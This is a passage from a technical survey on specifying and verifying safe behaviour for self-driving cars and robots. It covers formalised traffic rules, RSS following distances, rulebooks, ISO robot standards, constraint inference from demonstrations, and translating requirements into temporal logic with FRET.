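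Other work has formalised more traffic rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) expresses rules for German dual carriageways in LTL. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions with and without signals. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a procedure for translating traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language.

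### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the nine rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. They left out the rule about vehicles joining from a slip road because the recordings contained no slip roads.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.92% |
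| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not overtake on the right, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop, do not turn or reverse, form an emergency lane (three rules) | 100% each |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how drivers behave, because the situations in which those rules apply did not arise. For example, drivers must form an emergency lane only in congested or slow-moving traffic, so any car on a clear road satisfies that rule automatically.

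The share of vehicles that complied with all eight rules is low because different vehicles broke different rules. If no vehicle had broken more than one rule, 34.7% would have complied with all eight, which is close to the actual share. A few reckless drivers therefore cannot account for most of the violations.

The low score for safe distance is surprising because the required gap is short at equal speeds, but the gap grows quickly when the car behind is faster. At 35 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, the formula requires 42 m. A driver who closes in on a slower car and then moves out to overtake could easily break the rule for a second or two. The recordings do not show whether a police officer or a passenger would have objected. Some of these runs may have been dangerous, and others may have been ordinary driving that the formula prohibits. An evaluator would have to examine individual cases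 to tell which violations matter and which occur because the rule is too strict.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care for cars. The duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, but it sets no numerical standard. The team wanted a rule that engineers could prove a car obeys, because testing alone would take too long. They estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes at most one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again after each change to its software.

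RSS covers decisions that are unsafe even when all the hardware and software work as designed, a type of hazard that the later standard ISO 21448 also addresses. It formalises five rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

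or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it will then at least apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

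- During the response time the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s.
- It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 m to stop, which makes 39.75 m in all.
- The front car travels 15² / 16 = 14.06 m before it stops.
- The safe distance is therefore 39.75 − 14.06 = 25.69 m.

If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the rear car would need the full 39.75 m. The 14 m reduction depends entirely on an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula has almost the same structure, but with their parameters it requires only 5 m between the same two cars.

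Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the formula into a driving rule, which they call the *proper response*. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. They prove by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each response keeps the cars apart until the danger ends, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the model avoids collisions along the direction of travel.

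Both proofs depend on the limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started 25.69 m behind and gave the slowest response allowed would hit it at about 4.7 m/s, despite obeying RSS throughout. The front car would stop even more abruptly if it ran into a stationary lorry.

Raising B makes the proof cover more real situations but makes the car leave larger gaps. At the extreme, the car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They therefore recommend that regulators set reasonable values for the parameters.

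Sogokon and colleagues report a different criticism, that RSS focuses on preventing the car from causing an accident rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. The fifth RSS rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. But where an evasive manoeuvre would itself cause a collision, RSS does not take into account which collision would hurt people less.

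### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule, such as when the only way round an obstacle crosses a solid line. Engineers can write exceptions into individual rules. For instance, Maierhofer and colleagues' ban on abrupt braking does not apply when the car ahead is too close. But someone has to notice each conflict first. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal models of several traffic rules so that a program can look for conflicts between them.

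Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, accept that rules conflict and rank them by priority. They developed the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns a trace a number for how badly the trace violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Trace x is at least as good as trace y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

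In their simplest example, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. Swerving is better because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of property safety and animal safety, which might be left unranked relative to each other. Developers at nuTonomy settled the remaining choices until the planning software had a complete ranking.

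Unlike an LTL formula, a rulebook only ranks traces. Censi and colleagues do not rule any out, because a car facing only bad outcomes still has to choose one. A passed check can therefore establish that the car chose the best available trace according to the rulebook, but not that anyone would find that trace acceptable.

It also leaves someone to decide the order, and one of their experiments shows that this choice can change which vehicle the car hits. They made the planning software respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When collisions for which the car was at fault counted as worse, it stayed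 in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. This reduced the company's liability but made the impact faster.

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not make such choices, and that the most important priorities belong in regulations that follow public debate. Their production software used about 15 rules, but they estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

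Researchers have mostly continued to choose the order of the rules themselves. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks safe distance above a rule on overtaking. It ranks Maierhofer and colleagues' rule on overtaking on the right lowest, because that rule mainly affects traffic efficiency. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort. It offers its rankings only as reference baselines, since different driving contexts call for different priorities. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rulebook as a set of rules and their order, so users still have to supply the order.

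The Highway Code officially ranks road users rather than rules. It puts those most at risk in a collision at the top, and gives the greatest responsibility to people in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm. This ranking gives engineers a reason to put a pedestrian's safety above a passenger's comfort, but it does not determine which of two vehicles a car should hit.

### The careful and competent driver

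Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human drivers as the benchmark for self-driving vehicles instead of listing what the vehicles must do. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act also requires the vehicles to drive legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It therefore does not require that a vehicle never break a rule, a requirement that would have been hard to reconcile with the conflicts described above.

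Comparing a car with a careful driver covers situations that no rule mentions, because people can always ask what that driver would have done. The comparison is less useful as a specification, since nobody can check a trace against it without first deciding how a careful driver behaves. Average behaviour is a poor guide if the average driver is not careful, and in the German recordings only about 37% of vehicles satisfied every rule tested. The standard also leaves open whether a car must match a careful driver in each situation or only overall. A car that was far safer than people on motorways but somewhat worse near horses might meet the standard on total casualties, though riders would have good reason to object.

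The statement of safety principles is meant to settle questions of this kind. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on it in June 2025, and the government planned at the time to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The statement can take effect only after ministers have consulted on it and laid it before Parliament.

### Standards for robots in factories and homes

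Outside traffic, the nearest equivalent to a traffic code is a set of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Committees of specialists write the standards and ISO sells the text, so they are less public than the Highway Code. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, was revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. One part is for robot manufacturers and the other is for companies that install robots. The revision includes material from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work close to people. It treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than of the robot, since an arm that is harmless when handing over foam blocks may be dangerous when handing over knives.

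One protective method in ISO/TS 15066 resembles the RSS calculation. The robot must keep far enough from a person to stop before they make contact, allowing for the distance each of them covers while it stops. Unless the system measures the person's speed, the calculation assumes that they walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, which a child running down a corridor would exceed. The hospital robot from the earlier examples takes half a second and 0.3 m to stop. A visitor walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so to keep half a metre between them the robot would have to start braking when the visitor is 1.6 m away, twice the distance in the earlier braking rule.

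ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that assist or carry people. It excludes medical devices, so a robot that holds patients during an X-ray would probably fall outside it. Its scope extends to domestic animals and property where appropriate, so a team that consulted it might have thought of the pets that the dressing-robot analysis omitted. Manufacturers following the standard must also deal with hazards from incorrect autonomous actions, but which actions are incorrect depends on the home. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally.

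### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Safety standards for machinery usually assume that a machine without power is safe. Under the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must either cut power to the motors immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so it falls over when an emergency stop cuts the power.

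A requirement that the motors lose power within half a second of the button press is therefore easy to check, but a humanoid could meet it and still collapse onto the person beside it. The dressing robot had a related problem, because a sudden stop could hurt someone who was leaning on it. A better requirement might be that the robot lowers itself into a stable position within a few seconds before losing power, although that is too long if its hand is crushing someone's arm.

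A controlled descent also depends on the software that keeps the robot balanced. Engineers trust a conventional emergency stop partly because it works even if the control software has failed. If a learned policy controls the robot's balance and someone pressed the button because that policy misbehaved, a descent under the same policy may fail as well. The designers would need either a separate controller for the descent or a way to keep people far enough away for the robot to fall safely.

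ISO's robotics committee is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025 and can change considerably before publication, so engineers who want to use its requirements should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue. Until ISO publishes the standard, a humanoid's manufacturer cannot claim to conform to it and has to justify the robot's stopping behaviour through its own hazard analysis.

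## Learning requirements from demonstrations and recorded behaviour

Codes and standards leave out much of what competent people do. A hospital porter may park a trolley clear of the fire exit even if his employer never wrote a rule requiring this. Recordings of his rounds could reveal requirements that no document contains, and researchers have two main ways to extract them. Specification mining searches for a temporal-logic formula that fits recorded traces. Constraint inference looks for places or actions that an expert avoided even when that took extra effort.

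### Mining a formula from traces

*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys programs that learn LTL formulas from examples. These programs usually take a set of positive traces, which show acceptable behaviour, and a set of negative traces, which show unacceptable behaviour. They search for the smallest formula that every positive trace satisfies and every negative trace violates. A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas, so "G not collision" has size 3, counting the predicate, its negation and the whole formula.

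One common method finds the smallest formula that fits the traces by trying each size in turn, starting from 1. At each size, the program translates the question of whether any formula fits into propositional logic and passes it to a solver, stopping at the first size with a solution. Other programs enumerate formulas directly, which is faster but often doesn't guarantee finding the smallest. Neural networks can handle large and noisy collections of traces, but the formulas they produce may not fit every trace.

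Users can narrow the search by supplying a template, which is a formula with blanks. In signal temporal logic, the blanks are often thresholds or time limits. Suppose a nurse drives the hospital delivery robot by remote control for three rounds, and everyone concerned accepts all three.

| Round | Closest distance to a person | Distance from parking place to fire exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | 6 m |
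| 2 | 0.7 m | 9 m |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 14 m |

With d for the distance to the nearest person and e for the distance to the exit, an engineer might offer two templates:

G (d ≥ c) and G (parked implies e ≥ k)

The program has to fill in c and k. All values of c up to 0.7 and of k up to 6 fit the three rounds. If the program picks the strictest values that fit, it returns the rules "always stay at least 0.7 m from people" and "never park within 6 m of the fire exit". The hospital's original specification lacked the second rule.

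The program inferred this rule from the three rounds only because the log included the distance to the exit and the engineer supplied a template about parking. The 6 m distance also has no special meaning. The nurse may have parked there because of a power socket, and the fire officer might accept 2 m.

### What positive examples leave open

Many other formulas also fit the three rounds. The loosest is "true", which every trace satisfies. As Neider and Roy point out, it is also the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples, so a program that searches for the smallest fitting formula will return it. The strictest is a long formula that describes the three rounds step by step and forbids everything else, so a fourth round in which the robot passed a visitor one centimetre further away would violate it.

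The formula "true" allows all behaviour, so it causes no over-restriction, but its specification gap contains everything that people reject. The formula that lists the three rounds has no gap, provided people were right to accept those rounds, but it rules out almost everything the robot could usefully do. Both formulas fit the recordings perfectly, as do the hospital's 0.5 m rule and the mined 0.7 m rule. Since the data give no reason to prefer one of them, the choice has to come from the method.

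One method in the survey limits the formula's size and looks for a formula that is as specific as possible, meaning that no other formula within the limit both fits the examples and implies it. The program starts with a formula that fits, then generates a negative example to direct the search towards a narrower one. It stops when it can't find anything narrower. No person has judged these generated examples, so the program may label a harmless round as negative only because a narrower formula could exclude it. A larger size limit also allows formulas that follow the recorded rounds more closely.

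Picking the strictest fit also means that a single trace can change the result. If the nurse takes a parcel from the robot's tray in a fourth round, the closest distance drops to 0.1 m and the mined distance rule becomes "always stay at least 0.1 m from people". This rule permits handovers, but it also lets the robot pass every visitor at 0.1 m. A better formula would make an exception for handovers, but the program can find it only if the template has a place for the exception and the log records when handovers take place.

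Some programs tolerate noise by allowing a formula to misclassify a small proportion of the traces. This helps if a sensor fault or a mistaken label has corrupted a few of them. But if one trace in a thousand records a real accident, a formula that ignores it still classifies 99.9% of the traces correctly.

### Adding bad examples

Negative traces rule out "true" and can limit a threshold from the other side. If the hospital adds the rejected night when the robot parked 0.4 m from the exit, and the parking template has to account for the rejection, k must be more than 0.4 and at most 6. The data then support some rule about parking but don't determine the distance.

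A negative label usually applies to a whole trace, so the program also has to infer what went wrong. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in a simple game where a player crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into any of three holes. They gave their program two successful games and two that ended in a hole. It correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal, but its safety rule was "never move up", which separated the good games from the bad ones by coincidence.

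They then built a controller from the learned rules and let it play, but it moved straight down and fell into a hole. They added that game as a negative example, and the program learned to avoid two of the holes. The next controller fell into the third, which the player had not entered in any earlier game. After one more negative example, the rule covered all three holes and the controller won consistently. The rule also worked on boards with a different layout because it compared the player's position with the positions of the holes.

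Each correction in this example required a fall, which doesn't matter in a game but would be an incident in a hospital. Neider and Roy note that negative examples may be infeasible or dangerous to collect for systems such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices. Simulation avoids the danger, but somebody must include the hazard in the simulator and label the result as bad. An engineer can also show users a trace that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and ask which verdict is right.

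### Shortcuts that the expert avoided

Constraint inference extracts negative examples from good behaviour. Suppose a porter always takes a 23 m route from the lift to the storeroom, although the direct route is 20 m. The direct route passes the open door of an MRI scanner room, where the magnet could pull in a metal trolley. An observer who assumes that the porter wants the shortest permitted route can infer that something on the direct route is forbidden, even without knowing anything about magnets.

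Chou, Berenson and Ozay turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). The algorithm requires the expert's cost function, such as distance travelled, and a model of how the machine moves.

1. For each demonstration, it generates many cheaper trajectories with the same start and goal that the machine could physically follow.
2. It treats each of these as unsafe, because otherwise an expert who minimises cost would have chosen it or something cheaper.
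3. It divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label them so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every cheaper trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.

The third step is an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. Its solution is often ambiguous, because a long shortcut crosses many cells and any of them could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate shortcuts that replace only a short stretch of the demonstration. If such a shortcut crosses only one cell that the expert's route avoids, that cell must be unsafe.

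They measured the benefit on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there were 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden areas. The table shows how many remained as they added demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Possible areas, using safe routes only | Possible areas, using avoided shortcuts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
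| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ only in whether one cell, another cell, or both are unsafe. No task on this grid has a shortcut that passes through only one of these two cells, so further demonstrations by the same shortest-path expert could not show which possibility is correct.

This method can use demonstrations of different tasks, provided the same constraint applies to all of them. A porter going to the pharmacy, the kitchen and the storeroom approaches the scanner from different sides, so these trips together reveal more of its boundary than repeated trips along one route. Variety helps only if the tasks give the porter a reason to cross the boundary. A hundred rounds that end at the same charging bay show little about where else a robot may park. The assumption that the tasks share a constraint can also be wrong. For example, a corridor that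 porters avoid during visiting hours may be acceptable at night.

### What demonstrations can prove

Even with perfect demonstrations, most of a forbidden area usually cannot be proven unsafe. To prove that a point is unsafe, the algorithm needs a shortcut on which every other point is known to be safe. A shortcut that reaches deep into a forbidden area has to pass through other forbidden points, and any of these could explain why the expert avoided the shortcut.

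Chou and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the robot moves at most Δx between recorded time steps, any point the method can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the forbidden area's edge. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s and records its position twice a second, this is a band half a metre wide. If the recordings are continuous in time, the band shrinks to the edge itself.

A complete band would protect the robot, because the robot could not reach the interior in steps of half a metre without first landing in the band. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on what the method can learn, and the proven part is often much smaller. An expert who minimises distance and travels in a straight line has no shorter alternative, so the demonstration reveals no forbidden points. Along a long straight edge of the forbidden area, there may be no shortcut with only one point inside, in which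 case that part of the edge remains unproven.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) makes a stronger assumption, that the forbidden area has a simple shape such as a box or a union of boxes, and this allows stronger conclusions. To classify a point, the program checks whether any combination of boxes that contains the point fits the demonstrations. If none does, the point must be safe. The program then checks for a combination that leaves the point out, and if none fits, the point must be unsafe. If both kinds of combination fit, the program labels the point as uncertain.

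This third answer is useful because it shows where an engineer needs more information. The other two answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the assumed shape has at least as many boxes as necessary. With too few, the program may declare a forbidden point safe. Chou and colleagues show that the demonstrations alone cannot establish how many boxes are enough, since there could always be another forbidden area that no demonstration came near.

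In a simulated test with a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup near a person, the program recovered the limits on position and tilt almost exactly from seven optimal demonstrations. With five demonstrations given by a person in virtual reality, the learned limits were slightly too strict. These results show that the method can work with very little data, but the team supplied the constraint's correct shape and chose informative demonstrations. Someone working from a hospital's ordinary logs would have neither advantage. In a simpler two-dimensional test with random demonstrations, the program still learned the constraint but needed more demonstrations.

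### Preference or prohibition

People rarely take the shortest permitted route. If an expert's route may be up to 10% longer than the shortest permitted one, we can conclude only that routes shorter than the expert's length divided by 1.1 are unsafe. For the porter's 23 m route, that limit is 20.9 m, so his detour is still evidence that the 20 m route is unsafe. If his route may be up to 20% longer, the limit drops to 19.2 m, and the detour no longer shows that the 20 m route is unsafe. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes somewhat better than the drivers' own as only probably unsafe, and this test had the largest errors in the 2018 paper.

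The porter might also care about something other than distance. If he takes the longer route to greet a friend at reception, an algorithm that assumes he minimises distance will infer a forbidden area that does not exist. An engineer could try to learn his preferences from the same recordings using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's reward from their behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show why this is difficult in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the safety constraints are already known and ask how precisely the demonstrations determine the reward.

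In the simplest example, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first earns nothing, the second earns 2, and there is a small bonus for varying the choice. Without a safety rule, she would choose the second action 88% of the time. A rule limits this to 75%, so she chooses it 75% of the time. She would behave the same way if the second action earned 3 or 10 with the same rule, or if it earned about 1.1 with no rule.

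They show in general that demonstrations determine the reward less precisely whenever a safety constraint limits the expert's behaviour. They also prove, under technical conditions, that a learned reward transfers reliably to arbitrary new safety limits and slightly different surroundings only if the demonstrations determine the expert's reward up to a constant. These theorems concern recovering rewards and do not rule out recovering constraints. But the example shows that the same recordings can fit both a strong preference limited by a rule and a weaker preference with no rule. Constraint inference avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the cost is known, but if the assumed cost is wrong, the method can infer a false rule or miss a real one.

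### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to robots whose motion nobody can describe with simple equations. In a typical scheme, a program trains a policy to maximise reward under the current guess at the constraints. It then compares the policy with the expert, adds a constraint against high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, and repeats. The policy may break the real constraint many times during training. Versions that learn from a fixed dataset avoid this, but the dataset usually includes runs by other policies that may have been unsafe.

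Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, propose CF-KKT, a method that uses only the expert's safe runs. It learns a model of the robot's motion from those runs, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour, without ever running it on a robot.

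The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. In effect, if a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. A neural network learns to score the expert's behaviour as acceptable and the imagined shortcuts as forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a sequence more rewarding than the expert's must break the constraint at some step if the expert is perfectly optimal, the motion model is exact and the estimate of future reward is correct. Otherwise the expert could have done better by switching to that sequence. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. The proof also shows only that at least one step is forbidden, but training raises the average score over the whole sequence, so permitted steps nearby may be scored as forbidden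 too.

The tests of this approach used simulations in which the true constraint was known and could be compared with the learned one. In the easiest tests, the program was given the form of the constraint and had to find a single number from one expert run. Its estimates were almost exact for a quadcopter and a running robot. For a four-legged robot that was not allowed to move back beyond position −3, it estimated the limit as −2.05, which rules out some positions that are allowed. ICSDICE, the main competing method, estimated −3.99, which would let the robot move past the true limit.

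Zhang and colleagues tested how well CF-KKT learned the shape of the forbidden area in four mazes. They measured the overlap between the learned and true areas by dividing the area that both covered by the area that either covered. The average was 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. For this comparison they marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden, so the overlap does not measure whether a method can judge the size of the forbidden area. They also used each learned map to plan routes and measured the share of time steps that the robot spent in forbidden places.

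| Maze | Route planned with the true map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The robot sometimes cut corners even with the true map, so some of the remaining violations come from its steering. In the hardest tests, with five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. In the best case, they fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. CF-KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded expert steps, while the other methods also had 200,000 steps of less reliable behaviour.

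This clearly improves on the earlier method and avoids collecting dangerous data. But a robot that enters a forbidden area in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps would still do so often in a working day. CF-KKT also requires a known reward function, and the shortcuts it generates are only as accurate as its model of motion in places the expert did not go. The learned constraint is a neural network, so the fire officer could not read it to check whether it covers the exit.

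### Hazards too rare to appear

Some requirements leave no trace in the recordings because the situation that calls for them never arises. Suppose a hazard arises in one run in 5,000 and the runs are independent. The probability that 1,000 demonstrations contain no instance of it is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

An engineer who collects 1,000 demonstrations therefore has less than a one in five chance of recording the hazard even once, and would need about 15,000 for a 95% chance. Yet a hospital group with 20 robots that each make ten runs a day would encounter the hazard about every 25 days. The same arithmetic limits what violation-free test runs can establish.

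The real figures may be worse, because demonstrations are seldom independent. If one nurse records all 1,000 runs in the same corridor over two quiet weeks, the data may contain no evacuations, crowds or unsupervised children. Even one recorded instance may not be enough to identify the right rule, since it can fit several, as in the frozen lake example.

The calculation applies to rules that people reveal only when something happens, such as how a porter reacts when a child runs out of a side room. It does not apply to precautions, which people take even when nothing happens. The porter parks clear of the fire exit every night, although he may never see a fire. A thousand recordings would all show this habit, and an algorithm could learn it if the log recorded the exit and the porter could have parked somewhere more convenient. Demonstrations are therefore better evidence of everyday precautions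 than of emergency responses.

### Experts who add rules to their demonstrations

An expert can also state a rule that the demonstrations don't show. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot that must not move its hand faster than a certain speed near a fragile object. The rule takes one sentence to state, but a program might need many demonstrations to learn it. In one of their tasks, a person demonstrates how to pour from a cup and then adds the rule that the robot must not tip the cup until it is close to the bowl.

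The system learns from a demonstration and a rule by minimising the sum of two penalties. The first measures how far the robot's movement departs from the demonstration, and the second how badly it breaks the rule. If the rule requires a distance of at least 0.5 m and the robot comes as close as 0.3 m, the second penalty is about 0.2. The penalty for an "always" rule is based on the worst moment in the movement, and the penalty for an "eventually" rule on the best. A weight balances the two penalties. If the rule penalty has a low weight, the robot may follow the demonstration closely and still break the rule slightly.

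If the rule penalty is zero, the movement satisfies the rule, as long as the smooth approximations used in training are close enough to the exact values. This applies only to the situation evaluated, with the bowl in a particular place. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore also search for nearby situations in which the robot would break the rule, and train on those. This makes violations less likely in other situations, but a search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist.

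Adding rules helps with hazards that an expert knows about but can't easily demonstrate, provided the expert thinks to mention them. For example, the porter could say that trolleys must stay clear of beds during a cardiac arrest, even if no cardiac arrest occurred during the recording.

### Rules written by language models

Language models offer another source of rules, because their training data contain many descriptions of accidents and of what people consider dangerous. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to write "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language. Their programs generated undesirable situations from images of real scenes and from hospital reports of injuries, and derived rules from them. A further process added exceptions and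 finer distinctions to the rules.

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether a robot's behaviour would be desirable. With a generated constitution, a model's verdicts reached up to 84.3% agreement with human judgements, which was higher than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people. Later in 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of situations that turn from safe to unsafe.

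Injury reports partly address the problem of rare hazards, because they collect accidents from far more people than any set of demonstrations could include. They are less helpful for hazards like a robot parked across a fire exit, which may injure nobody for years and would then be recorded as part of a fire. An agreement of 84.3% also means that the model and people differ on about one verdict in six, and the average weights harmless and dangerous disagreements equally.

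The benchmark tests judgements about situations that are already described or depicted, but a working robot has to recognise the situation itself and then act on the rule. A constitution might well contain a rule such as "do not block routes that people may need in an emergency", which would cover the fire exit, the narrow doorway and the space around a person in cardiac arrest. But nobody can check a trace against this rule until someone decides which routes it covers and how much space a robot must leave.

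## Translating requirements into temporal logic

"Do not block routes that people may need in an emergency" is still a requirement in ordinary language, like most rules from hazard analyses and codes of practice. To turn it into a specification, someone has to choose predicates, decide when the rule applies and how quickly the robot must respond, and write a formula. Each choice affects which traces satisfy the formula. Software can help by restricting how people phrase a requirement, so that a program can translate it predictably, or by using a language model to translate free text.

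### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) write requirements in FRETISH, a limited form of English organised into fields, and the tool translates them into temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes this as a middle way between formal notation, which is often unintuitive, and unrestricted English, which is typically ambiguous.

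- *Scope*: the mode of operation in which the rule applies, such as "in detectionMode".
- *Condition*: what triggers the rule, such as "upon loss_of_user_tracking".
- *Component*: the part of the system that must respond, such as "Robot".
- *Timing*: when it must respond, such as "immediately", "before" another event or "within 30 seconds".
- *Response*: what must then be true, such as "satisfy motion_stopped".

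Writers can also add a probability. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory.

When Chakraborty and colleagues formalised the requirements for the dressing robot, one of them became

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With shortened names, FRET's LTL version of this sentence is

G ((not lost and X lost) implies X stopped) and (lost implies stopped)

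The part before the last "and" covers loss of tracking during the run. If the robot is tracking the user at one step but not the next, it must be stationary at that next step. The rest covers a run that begins without tracking, in which case the robot must be stationary from the start.

"Immediately" here means in the same logical time step, and Chakraborty and colleagues caution that this does not mean the machine responds with zero delay. Suppose the software runs 20 steps a second and the arm is moving at 0.4 m/s. The arm needs several steps to come to rest, so a trace of its true speed will violate the formula. If engineers define "stopped" as "the software has sent the stop command", the trace satisfies the formula while the arm is still coasting. The tracker may also wait half a second before it reports that the user is gone. The arm moves 20 cm in that time without violating the formula,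 because "lost" is not yet true.

Less obviously, the word "upon" triggers the rule only at the step where tracking is lost, so the following trace satisfies the formula.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking lost | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot stopped | no | yes | no | no |

The robot pauses for one step and then moves again without knowing where the user is. FRETISH also has the word "whenever", which applies a rule at every step where the condition is true. With "whenever", the formula would be G (lost implies stopped), and this trace would violate it. Few readers would notice a difference between the two words in ordinary English.

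### The decisions behind 117 formulas

Chakraborty and colleagues formalised all 146 requirements from the dressing robot's hazard analysis. An expert on the robot reviewed the list and supplied context. Two researchers then wrote the requirements in FRETISH, and the robot expert and a FRET specialist checked every one. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the robot expert, or roughly four minutes per requirement. The team did not record how many points needed clarification, so we cannot tell from the study how many formulas would have been wrong without the expert.

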